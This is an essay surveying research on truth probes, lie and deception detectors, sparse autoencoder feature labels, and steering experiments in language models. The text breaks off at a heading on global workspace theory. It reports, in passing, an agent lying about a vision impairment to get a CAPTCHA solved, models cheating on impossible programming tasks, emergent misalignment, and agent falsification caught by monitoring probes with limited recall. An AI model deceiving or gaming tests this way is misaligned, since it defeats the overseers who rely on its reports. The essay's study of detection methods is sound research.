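Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, give a longer list, including "true and easy to verify online" and "true or believed by most Westerners". They doubt that better data can rule out all of these. Researchers need statements they can label with confidence, and these tend to be well known, easy to check and uncontroversial.

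Levinstein and Herrmann tested whether Azaria and Mitchell's classifier still worked when statements were negated. They rebuilt it for a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and it was 81% to 83% accurate on scientific facts. On negated versions of those facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", it was 37% to 41% accurate. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to between 53% and 60%.

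A score of 37% is more informative than 50% would have been, because it means the classifier was systematically wrong. A classifier that tracked whether "earth", "orbits" and "sun" go together would label both "The earth orbits the sun" and its negation as true, and so get the negation wrong.

CCS did no better. Levinstein and Herrmann gave it pairs of simple sentences with and without "not", and it reached a very low loss but an accuracy of only 50% to 57%. At two of the three layers, the probe had mostly learned which sentence contained "not". This almost minimizes the loss, because a statement and its negation always get opposite answers. They accept that there is probably a better way to remove the effect of "not" from the activations.

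### Banana, Shed and Alice

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the problem isn't specific to negation. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter "z". Let the probe answer $p(x^+) = 1$ and $p(x^-) = 0$ if it does, and the reverse if it doesn't. Then

$$L = [1 - (1 - 0)]^2 + \min\{1, 0\}^2 = 0,$$

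which is the lowest possible loss. A second theorem, for a slightly corrected version of the loss, covers probes that are less than certain. Given any such probe, another exists with the same loss and whatever answers one likes.

The theorems don't show that training will find a probe for the letter "z", or that a linear probe could even represent that property, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They took prompts about whether a film review was positive or negative and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each. CCS and two other methods that don't use labels fell to 50% accuracy on the reviews. Many of the CCS probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. A probe trained on labels still worked well, so the activations did contain information about whether a review was positive or negative.

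In a more realistic version, Farquhar and colleagues wrote a prompt that described Alice as an expert on reviews and gave her opinion, which they had chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the reviewer's. In a footnote, they warn against calling this an "Alice's belief" direction, because the probe might only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end matches the one in Alice's opinion.

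That explanation is less plausible for another of their experiments, in which Alice gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. The probes had to classify a new text before Alice had said anything about it. For texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given, but these probes did well on other topics.

The consistency term may not matter much. Principal component analysis, which finds the line along which activations vary most, made mostly the same predictions as CCS without using consistency. The search was for "latent knowledge," but nothing in the method ensured that the probe would find it.

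### The difference between two averages

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, designed experiments to rule out some of the alternatives. They used simple statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, and included opposites such as "larger than" and "smaller than". Their probe is also simple. If $\mu^+$ is the average of the activations for true statements and $\mu^-$ the average for false ones, the direction is

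$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-.$$

A standard probe is trained to find the boundary that best separates true statements from false ones, and its direction may tilt to reduce interference from another feature. Taking the difference between the two groups' average activations avoids this problem.

The probes transferred well between some very different topics. In the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained on comparisons of numbers were more than 95% accurate on the meanings of Spanish words.

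To test whether the direction tracked probability, they also trained probes on text that was neither true nor false and ended in a likely or an unlikely word. These probes did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements tend to be improbable. For example, the model rates "France" as the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in", which makes the statement false. So the probes trained on true and false statements tracked something other than probability.

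Marks and Tegmark then tested whether the model uses the direction. They gave it two Spanish translations labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE", followed by a new one to label, and added $\theta$ to the activations for false statements or subtracted it for true ones. Let $D$ be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". For false statements, the size of the effect is

$$\frac{D_{\text{false, shifted}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}}.$$

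Suppose that $D$ is normally 0.8 for true statements and −0.8 for false ones, and the shift raises it to 0.56 for the false ones. The effect is then $1.36 / 1.6 = 0.85$, where 1 would mean that the model treats false statements just like true ones. These are some of the results for the model with 13 billion parameters:

| Source of the direction | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages, cities with and without "not" | 0.85 | 0.97 |
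| Standard probe, same statements | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| CCS, same statements | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| Difference between averages, likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The first row is good evidence that the model uses this direction, or something close to it, to label statements. The last row weakens the case that the direction represents truth, because a direction from text with no truth value also had a large effect. Marks and Tegmark suggest this is because true translations are usually also probable ones. Shifting activations for negated statements, where truth and probability often diverge, would have been a better test. Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that they can't distinguish truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable" with simple, uncontroversial statements.

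### Two directions instead of one

In 2024 Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, offered an explanation for the failures on negated statements. They found two directions. One, $t_G$, separates true from false statements in general. The other, $t_P$, depends on polarity, meaning whether the statement contains a negation. Roughly,

$$h \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau \pi\, t_P,$$

where $\tau$ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $\pi$ is 1 for ordinary statements and −1 for negated ones.

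Ordinary true and false statements therefore differ along $t_G + t_P$, and negated ones along $t_G - t_P$. A probe trained only on ordinary statements finds the first of these. How well it separates the negated ones depends on

$$(t_G + t_P) \cdot (t_G - t_P) = |t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2.$$

If $t_P$ is the longer vector, this is negative and the probe classifies negated statements backwards, which would explain an accuracy of 37%. Training on both affirmative and negated statements lets researchers isolate $t_G$. *Truth is Universal* reports that a linear classifier then achieved 93.8% accuracy on 52 realistic scenarios in which the model might have lied.

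Bürger and colleagues analysed a single layer, layer 12. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), Poulis, Crovella and Terzi repeated the analysis at all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, the polarity direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%, and after that the general direction dominated. At layers 4 to 10, probes trained on ordinary statements labelled almost all true negated statements false and almost all false ones true. From the middle layers on, they classified negated statements well. The two-dimensional picture therefore seems to describe an intermediate stage of the model's processing.

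This doesn't explain every failure. Levinstein and Herrmann's classifiers did badly on negations in the last eight layers of an older model, where a general direction should already be dominant.

### How general is it?

Poulis and colleagues also used statements that a model can't check by recalling a fact, such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48" or a claim about how many of five listed cities are in Germany. Probes for these statements worked well only at later layers, and probes transferred much less well to tasks that needed several steps. Telling the model to assess whether a statement was correct changed the direction considerably and could make probes generalise better to factual statements.

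Other results also vary with the statements and the training data. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reviews work in which directions for different tasks were almost at right angles, and other work in which probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% accuracy on new ones. But probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred well. Liu, Chen and colleagues, in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, had raised the concern that probes only pick up accidental patterns in particular datasets. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports the more encouraging result that more capable models represent truth more consistently across negation.

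*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reconciles these findings by proposing that a model has many truth directions, some of which work in nearly every domain and others in only one. This fits the evidence, but it would fit almost any pattern of successes and failures unless it also predicts which statements share a direction. If the hypothesis is right, the phrase "the truth direction" is misleading mainly because it implies that there is only one.

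In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) give a plausible account of how such directions could arise. They trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tended to occur with other true statements, and false with false. In such data, one falsehood in a text makes another more likely, so keeping track of truth improves the model's predictions. The network first memorised individual facts and only much later separated true from false along a line. However, a direction that tracked whether the text was unreliable would be just as useful for these predictions as one that tracked whether a statement was false.

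### When to call it a belief

Some researchers argue that language models can't have beliefs because they only predict the next word. Levinstein and Herrmann think this confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproducing, and we still track the truth about many things because doing so helps us reproduce. Whether a language model also tracks the truth because doing so helps it predict text is an empirical question.

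Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for calling a representation a belief. Each can hold to a greater or lesser degree. Marks and Tegmark's direction does fairly well on some of them:

| Condition | What it requires | Marks and Tegmark's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is mostly right where the model should know the answer | Good on simple statements |
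| Coherence | It is consistent across negation, "and", "or" and rephrasing | Mixed: in the 13-billion-parameter model, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions, but in the 70-billion-parameter model they lined up |
| Uniformity | The same method of reading it works across subjects | Good from numbers to Spanish words, but Poulis and colleagues found limits in other models |
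| Use | The model relies on it as it would rely on a belief | Good for labelling statements, unknown for anything else |

A probe's accuracy doesn't by itself show that a model represents what is true. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone whose uncle is always wrong about stock prices. That person could make excellent forecasts by reversing the uncle's advice, but the forecasts wouldn't be the uncle's beliefs, because he doesn't use them when he buys stocks. Similarly, a probe can extract accurate answers from activations that the model uses for something else.

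The condition of use is the hardest to test, because a belief should affect many kinds of behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest shifting the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and then asking the model what to take out in the rain. If it recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, it was probably using the representation as a belief. Marks and Tegmark changed how a model labels statements, which could happen even if the model never used that direction to give advice.

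### From falsehood to lying

A person who says something false has lied only if they believed it was false and meant to mislead. Bürger and colleagues describe lying in models as "knowingly outputting false statements", so a lie detector has to do more than detect falsehood. Most experiments meet the "knowingly" condition by telling the model to lie. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a dataset in which a reply counts as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly.

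This is a clear operational definition, but it covers a lot of behaviour that people wouldn't ordinarily call lying. Marks and Tegmark classify a false answer to the instruction "Answer this question incorrectly" as compliance.

Such instructions also make it easy for a probe to detect the wrong thing. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on honest answers and lies about one subject, then tested it on others. It reports perfect scores for a probe trained on history, but every prompt for a lie began by proposing a fiction game, while the honest prompts were short, direct questions. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the game.

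*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests eight earlier probes on models playing characters with false views. It points out that developers present some of these as deception probes but effectively trained them to detect lies. Lying and deception differ because a true statement can also deceive. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models reliably mislead without saying anything false, which even a perfect detector of false statements would miss.

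Deception may not correspond to a single direction either. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish deceptive from honest arguments. Accuracy was at chance for models with 1.5 billion parameters and above 90% for the best of the larger models. They then repeatedly removed the direction they had found and looked for another, finding between 20 and nearly 100 per model. Some of these might track style or topic, since each only had to help separate the same two groups of arguments. The next section covers similar problems with sparse autoencoder features labelled "deception".

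The best test so far of whether probes detect hidden beliefs is the UK AI Security Institute's *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026), which evaluated four lie detectors on 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. When the prompt induced the model to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. Cooney also trained 13 models to say the opposite of what they believed, and checked their written reasoning for the hidden beliefs. The probes and a detector based on output probabilities did much worse on these models. Only a judge that read the written reasoning still did well (balanced accuracy 0.82), partly because Cooney had used that reasoning to choose the models. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

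A narrower detector could still be useful for monitoring. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports that a probe for falsification by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979, meaning that a randomly chosen deceptive case would score higher than a randomly chosen honest one 97.9% of the time. But at a threshold that wrongly flagged 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught only 56.8% of the deceptive runs, and at a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 18.9%. Over a run with 50 neutral turns, a 2% rate would produce one false alarm on average.

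The agents in that test were Gemini models, but the activations came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed a replay of their actions. The probe therefore detected signs of falsification in GLM's representation of Gemini's behaviour. This is useful evidence about the behaviour, but not about what Gemini "knew".

### How the claim was retold

Summaries for wider audiences often leave out these distinctions. In *Can AI Lie?* (2024), the software company PromptLayer compares Bürger and colleagues' two-dimensional subspace to "a hidden compass within the AI's brain" and says their method works even when the AI is "trying to hide its dishonesty". The research institute IAIFI introduces Marks and Tegmark's work by asking readers to imagine an assistant who "occasionally lies to you". But Marks and Tegmark supplied all the statements themselves and explicitly excluded deception from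 what they meant by truth.

The researchers had encouraged this reading. In their introduction, Marks and Tegmark mention a GPT-4-based agent that claimed to have a vision impairment to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA for it. The example explains why someone might want a lie detector, but a reader could easily assume that the experiments were about such cases. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) observe that the public often assumes models "know" things, and they prefer to call what models store probabilistic knowledge.

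Some recent titles are more cautious than Azaria and Mitchell's, including Poulis and colleagues' "Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs" and "One Probe Won't Catch Them All" (2026), whose subtitle calls for "targeted" deception detection. A probe aimed at one kind of deception would need a narrower name than "lie detector", and researchers could test it on the cases the name covers.

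## Features named after mental states: deception, personas and emotions

To train a truth probe, researchers choose a property and then look for a direction that corresponds to it. With a sparse autoencoder, they first train it to produce thousands or even millions of features and then decide what to call them. Some features get labels such as "Acts of deception and dishonesty", which describe human behavior that involves beliefs and intentions. In 2025 one team steered several features with labels like this, and headlines said the team had turned down an AI's "ability to lie".

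### How a feature gets its label

Given a model's activations $a$, a sparse autoencoder computes a list of feature activations $f$ and uses it to rebuild $a$:

$$f = \sigma(W_{enc}\,a + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}.$$

The function $\sigma$ typically sets negative numbers to zero, and training keeps most entries of $f$ at zero for any given token. The first equation determines when feature $i$ is active, and the second determines its contribution, which is a multiple of its direction $d_i$, the $i$-th column of $W_{dec}$.

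Most labels are based only on when a feature activates. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) outlines the standard procedure, in which one language model describes the passages that activate a feature and another uses only that description to predict where the feature will be active in new text. More accurate predictions give the description a higher score.

Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this method in 2023, when they had GPT-4 describe the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) report in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* that only about 1,000 of the descriptions scored 0.8 or more out of 1. They add that a high score can be hard to interpret, because the model that makes the predictions may guess well even from a poor description.

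Researchers can check only a few labels themselves. A typical sparse autoencoder has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, and *DECODE* (2026) reports that researchers usually inspect about a hundred by hand. They also have no list of correct labels to check against.

### What the score misses

A label can be much too broad and still score well. Suppose a feature activates only when a spy in a novel uses a cover story, and a language model labels it "deception". The label is tested on 50 passages that activate the feature and 50 random passages that don't. All 50 of the activating passages involve deception, and perhaps one of the random passages does too, so the label is right for 99 of the 100. Yet the feature doesn't activate on passages about tax fraud, bluffing at poker or a child who denies breaking a vase. Such passages are too rare in random text to lower the score much. *Rethinking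 SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the general problem that scores depend too much on how many of a feature's activations the label covers, so broad labels do well even when they are inaccurate.

One solution is to make the test harder. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds passages where a feature with a similar direction is active but the tested feature is not. It also draws examples from every quarter of the tested feature's activation range, so the test covers weak activations as well as strong ones. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* discusses another test, in which a language model writes new passages that fit the label to see whether they activate the feature. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) avoids labels by having a judge try to pick out which of several passages doesn't activate the feature.

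A label can also fit most of a feature's activity and fail on particular words. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a feature in the language model Gemma-2-2B that seemed to detect tokens starting with "S". Its F1 score was 0.81 (1 is perfect), but it did not activate on "short". A feature specific to the word "short" activated instead, and it also encoded the fact that the word starts with "S". When the researchers removed the first-letter part of this second feature's direction, ablating the feature no longer affected how well the model identified the first letter.

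They call this feature absorption, and it follows from how people train sparse autoencoders. Many versions penalise the sum of the feature activations. Let $s$ and $h$ be perpendicular unit vectors for "starts with S" and "short", and suppose the model's activations for the word "short" are $s + h$. If one feature supplies $s$ and another supplies $h$, the penalty is $1 + 1 = 2$. A single feature with the direction $(s+h)/\sqrt{2}$ can reconstruct the activations equally well with a penalty of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, as long as the "starts with S" feature is inactive.

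Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every sparse autoencoder they tested on a language model, including hundreds that others had published. They warn that absorption matters most when someone relies on a feature to track something like deceptive behaviour. For example, a "deception" feature might not activate on a phishing email because a "phishing" feature has absorbed that case. Turning down the "deception" feature would then leave part of the model's representation of deception in place.

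Labels based on the inputs that activate a feature may also misdescribe its effect on the output. A feature that is active on questions about symptoms might make the model recommend seeing a doctor, and the label "medical symptoms" doesn't describe that effect. *SAEExplainer* (2026) therefore scores a label separately on the inputs that activate the feature and on the feature's effect on the output.

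### Good labels for a network that has learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested the labelling procedure on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, after replacing the trained weights with random numbers. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations and had a language model label 100 features from each autoencoder. For the larger networks, the labels scored about as well as labels for the trained versions. As a control, they gave each token new random numbers every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance.

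Many of the labels for the random networks may well have been accurate. A random network responds to the word "short" in much the same way each time, so a sparse autoencoder can find a feature for it, and "the word 'short'" describes that feature well. Heap and colleagues found that features of random networks mostly responded to one token or a few, while features in the later layers of trained models were less tied to particular tokens. A label can therefore score well even if the network never learned the concept.

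### Turning down "deception"

*Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt, 2025) used features that already had labels. The researchers, at the company AE Studio, first prompted seven GPT, Claude and Gemini models to focus on "any focus itself", then asked what, if anything, the direct subjective experience was. The models reported an experience in 66% to 100% of runs. After control prompts, such as one about the history of Rome, six of the seven almost never did, but Claude 4 Opus often still did.

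Berg and colleagues tested whether such reports were role-play by steering features in Llama 3.3 70B. They used a sparse autoencoder from Goodfire and chose features whose labels mentioned deception or role-play. After the focus prompt, they asked the model whether it was subjectively conscious and told it to answer honestly. Without steering, it answered yes in 30% of runs. The table uses data from their summary page to show how often it answered yes in ten runs when they steered one feature at the strongest settings.

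| Label of the feature | Yes answers when suppressed | Yes answers when amplified |
|---|---|---|
| Characters pretending or feigning behavior | 9 | 3 |
| Maintaining deception or cover stories through careful actions | 9 | 0 |
| The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona | 10 | 1 |
| Tactical deception and misdirection methods | 7 | 1 |
| Acts of deception and dishonesty | 6 | 1 |
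| Instructions to maintain roleplay by concealing artificial nature | 10 | 0 |

The model's answer was yes in 96% of runs when two to four of the features were suppressed together, and in 16% when they were amplified together.

This was a reasonable test of the role-play explanation, and the result surprised the researchers. If the model claims to be conscious because it is role-playing, amplifying role-play should produce more of these claims, but it produced fewer. "Taken at face value", they wrote, this implies that "the models may be roleplaying their denials of experience".

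They also steered the features while Llama answered TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Llama answered truthfully 44% of the time with the features suppressed and 20% with them amplified, and they suggested that the features track "representational honesty". But they had a language model label each answer either truthful or deceptive, so repeating a popular myth counted as deception even if Llama was only mistaken.

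### From a label to a lie

News reports described the features as an ability to lie. The subheading of Live Science's *Switching off AI's ability to lie makes it more likely to claim it's conscious* stated that models from four companies had claimed to be conscious more often when settings for deception were turned down, although the article itself explains that the team steered only Llama. Tangermann used almost the same words in *If You Turn Down an AI's Ability to Lie, It Starts Claiming It's Conscious*, for the website Futurism. The Decoder's *New research finds LLMs report subjective experience most when roleplay is reduced* stayed closer to the paper, quoting its phrase "taken at face value" and suggesting that denials of consciousness might be simulated.

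*Claude and Performative Uncertainty*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, assumes that Berg and colleagues' suggestion about denials is correct, calls the features "the machinery of deception", and concludes that Claude "was being trained to lie about its beliefs". Its author acknowledges that nobody had steered these features in Claude and proposes that Anthropic repeat the experiment.

With the features numbered instead of named, as in McDermott's substitution, it is still true that suppressing features 1 to 6 made Llama say yes more often, but it no longer follows that Llama's denials were lies. To support that conclusion, researchers would have to show that these features are active when Llama itself deceives, not just when it processes text about deception. The features would also have to be active when Llama denies being conscious, which researchers could check by recording them while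 the unsteered model says no. Finally, Llama would need a belief about its own experience that the denial contradicts.

Some of Berg and colleagues' results fit the lying explanation badly. The feature with the plainest label, "Acts of deception and dishonesty", had the weakest effect when suppressed, while the two about an assistant's role-play had the strongest. With ten runs per setting, this could partly be chance. The answers Llama gave when the features were amplified are stronger evidence. In one, it called itself "a machine designed to maintain the illusion of awareness", and in another it described its words as a fabrication. If the features represent pretence as a topic, amplifying them would be expected to make the model write about pretence in this way. The name "affection neuron" had the same ambiguity.

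The control prompts are a bigger problem. Berg and colleagues suppressed the same features after the prompt about Rome, after one about consciousness as a concept, and with no preparation. In 20 runs of each, Llama never reported an experience. If these features were making Llama falsely deny having experiences, suppressing them should have had some effect here too. Berg and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on self-reference. But if Llama has experiences only while focusing on its own focus, its everyday denials would be true.

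### Other explanations and how to test them

Suppressing a feature about "concealing artificial nature" might weaken the model's representation of being artificial. The model would then answer more like the people who wrote its training data, nearly all of whom would say they are conscious. Berg and colleagues acknowledge a related possibility, that a model could imitate human self-descriptions without representing this as role-play, in which case the role-play features would not detect it.

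Another possibility is that steering changes what the model believes. Kaiser and Enderby (2026) suggest in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* that the model might come to "believe it is sentient" rather than stop lying about it, in a passage quoted by a commenter on "Claude and Performative Uncertainty". A later experiment makes this easier to imagine. Live Science's *Google scientists removed a critical 'consciousness safeguard' from AI models* reports that removing the block on claims of consciousness also made models more likely to say they believe in vampires, karma and ghosts. Few people would take the vampire claims as evidence that the models had previously been lying.

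The steering might instead loosen the training that makes chatbots deny being conscious. To test whether suppressing the features disables safety training as a whole, Berg and colleagues requested violent, toxic, sexual, political and self-harm content. Suppression didn't make the model produce any. The largest change came from amplifying the features, which raised average toxicity from 1.00 to 2.05 on a five-point scale. So suppression probably doesn't have this general effect, but Berg and colleagues accept that they can't rule out an effect on the training about consciousness in particular.

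Their controls vary the prompt and the topic but always steer the same features. Steering other features by the same amount would show whether the labels matter. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) does this for a different set of deception features, repeating each steering experiment on randomly chosen groups of features of the same size. It counts an effect as significant only if it stands out from the random groups' effects. A second useful control would be to ask Llama the reverse question, "Are you entirely without experience?" If suppressing the features also makes it answer yes to that, it has only become more likely to agree.

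Even when a direction is derived from deceptive behaviour, suppressing it more strongly may not further reduce deception. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) took one such direction from replies in which a model deceived without being instructed to. Slight suppression lowered the average fabrication score from 6.2 to 2.3. Suppression twice as strong raised the score to 20.4, although the text was still coherent, and suppression three times as strong raised it to 35.8. Random directions never produced a score above 11.8. It would therefore be wrong to describe the strongest setting as "turning off deception", since it increased fabrication.

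Kaiser and Enderby tried to check the denials in a different way. They asked models from three families, including Llama, about 50 questions, such as whether there is something it is like to be them. They also asked the same questions about humans, and the negation of each. Then they applied truth probes of the kinds described in the previous section. To separate what a model says from what it represents as true, they trained the probes partly on prompts that told the model to always answer "Yes", or always "No", whatever the question.

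The models said that humans are conscious and that they themselves are not, and the probes gave no clear evidence that the denials were untruthful. This counts against the idea that the models were hiding lies, but the probes have the weaknesses of other truth probes, and the main test didn't use the focus prompt. Kaiser and Enderby also overstate their results by calling them "evidence against sentience". A model might be sentient but represent itself as not sentient, or the reverse. Kaiser and Enderby's names for the two possible states, "belief" and "lying", need as much support as Berg and colleagues' "deception".

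Berg and colleagues say their results don't show that language models are conscious, a caveat Live Science reported. But they argue that training models not to report experience could teach them to hide their internal states. This argument depends on the disputed claim that the features track the model's own deception. If they instead represent pretence as a topic, the experiment gives no reason to think that a model trained to deny experience is learning to deceive.

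### A "toxic persona"

Berg and colleagues chose features by their labels and then steered them, whereas Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI steered features first and named them afterwards in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). (This is not the Wang whose team traced the Mary-and-John circuit.) The OpenAI team wanted to explain emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues discovered when they trained GPT-4o further on code with security holes and it began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang and colleagues got the same effect by training GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance.

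"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o and measured how much each feature's average activation rose after fine-tuning that made the model misaligned. The researchers steered the original model with each of the 1,000 features that rose most, and kept the ten that made it most misaligned without making more than 10% of its answers incoherent. Steering these features in the opposite direction reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The researchers read the passages that activated each feature and named it only after these tests, so the evidence that the features affect misalignment doesn't depend on their names.

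The most effective feature was feature 10 (the features were numbered by how much their activation had risen). It activated most on passages that were mainly toxic speech by morally questionable characters. It was also very active on jailbreaks that have the model adopt a persona, and steering it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. The researchers wrote, "We interpret it to represent a simulated character with consistent traits", and named it "toxic persona".

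"Persona" implies more than toxic language, because a character has traits that go together. The jailbreaks support that reading. So does the written reasoning of a model that OpenAI's team rewarded for bad answers, which sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" and is evidence that doesn't depend on the autoencoder. But steering feature 10 led to more illegal recommendations without more factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors.

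The collective name "misaligned persona" fits the other nine less well. Six concern sarcasm or something close to it, such as scathing reviews and understatement, and one is active on first-person prose, though a reader who knew only the name might assume that all ten represent villains. Some of the models may instead have learned that the conversation was a joke. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers than those trained on subtly wrong advice, and their "sarcasm in fiction" feature was more active. Wang and colleagues call their understanding of how the features relate to behaviour "limited". They also note that they already knew which misbehaviour to look for.

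The name did suggest further experiments, such as looking for the stories in the training data that personas might come from. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation in four open models. Steering single features made up to 62% of answers misaligned. They then searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This supports the idea that the features come from fiction about bad characters, though it doesn't show that each feature stands for one character.

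### "Desperation" and the word "functional"

In April 2026 Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, from "happy" to "brooding", and recorded the activation pattern that went with each word. The same patterns appeared in Claude's own conversations. When Claude repeatedly failed at an impossible programming task, the "desperation" pattern became active. Steering towards this pattern made the model cheat more, and steering away made it cheat less. *The Anthropic Problem*, a critical essay that describes this work, accepts the data but objects to the names.

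The researchers called these states "functional" emotions. Philosophers identify a functional state by its causes and effects, regardless of what it feels like or whether it feels like anything. Adolphs uses "fear" in a similar way, while LeDoux would reserve the word for the feeling. The title is also careful to refer to emotion concepts, since a novelist can use the concept of desperation without feeling desperate. The researchers also treat Claude as a character that the underlying model writes, so the emotions would belong to the character.

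"The Anthropic Problem" argues that researchers who start with 171 human words and a model trained on human text are bound to find human emotions. This is a fair objection to the first step, because if Claude can write a story about a desperate character, some pattern in its activations will accompany such stories. But the method did not guarantee that the same pattern would affect cheating on a programming task, so that result is evidence for the name.

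It doesn't rule out several narrower names, including "urgency" and "last resort". Steering towards each of these at the same strength would help distinguish them from desperation, as would looking for other things that desperate people do, such as accepting a bad bargain or begging for help.

The essay suggests calling the pattern a learned avoidance response instead, because training punishes failure, and compares it to "a trauma response". The first description predicts that the pattern would be weaker in a version of the model from before that training. The trauma comparison has at least as much surplus meaning as "desperation". The essay also uses the term "desperation neurons", which suggests a dedicated group of cells, but the researchers found patterns of activation.

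The qualifier "functional" distinguishes these states from feelings only if people keep it when they repeat the claim. "Functional desperation makes Claude cheat" describes a steering experiment, but "Claude cheats because it is desperate" is easier to remember and sounds like a report of a feeling. The term "deception feature" had no such qualifier.

### Labels that state their evidence

One way to avoid these problems is to let a machine choose the name. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VASAE*, train a sparse autoencoder so that each feature's direction stays close to the numbers that represent some token at the model's input. If $w_v$ is the vector for token $v$, the feature's name is the token with the highest

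$$s_i = \max_v \cos(d_i, w_v),$$

where a value of 1 means that the two directions are the same. In most layers of GPT-2 small, about 90% of features scored at least 0.8, and the autoencoder worked as well as an ordinary one. In the last layer they tested in Llama-3.1-8B, few features came close to any token. This may limit the method for features like "toxic persona", which no single token describes.

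Zhang and colleagues insist that such a name is not an explanation, and the training itself pulls each feature towards its token. Their more useful proposal is that anyone who names a feature should state what they are using it for and give the evidence for that use. They distinguish three uses. Here is what each would require of a feature labelled "deception":

| Use | Evidence it needs | A claim it could support |
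|---|---|---|
| Reading information from the model | Activity across many kinds of text, compared with similar features | "Active on stories about cover stories" |
| Explaining a computation | Ablation, patching and connections to other components | "Later layers use this to predict what a liar will say" |
| Controlling behaviour | Predictable changes in the output under steering | "Suppressing this after the focus prompt produces more yes answers" |

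Berg and colleagues have evidence of the third kind, but "representational honesty" is a claim of the second kind. The OpenAI team's list of ten features comes close to what Zhang and colleagues recommend. Each entry gives the feature's number, a short name, the tokens it most promotes and a description of the text that activates it. The paper reports the effects of steering separately. A reader who doubts that feature 10 is a persona can still see from its entry that it is active on "toxic speech and dysfunctional relationships".

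*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), which studies how AI agents use tools, describes its feature labels as "brief interpretability anchors" rather than definitive names. That is honest, but the caveat is in an appendix and is easily left out when someone quotes a label. A label that states the evidence, such as "active on text about pretence, raises yes answers when suppressed", would be safer, though longer.

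## The global workspace claim about Claude

Three months after Sofroniew and colleagues described "functional" emotions in Claude, many of the same Anthropic researchers published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), which took the term "global workspace" from a theory of consciousness. They reported that Claude relies on a small part of its internal activity when it reports on something or reasons in several steps, but that most of its processing can go on without that part. They named this small part the "J-space", after the method they used to find it, and argued that it works like the global workspace that some neuroscientists think makes information conscious in the brain.

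### Global workspace theory

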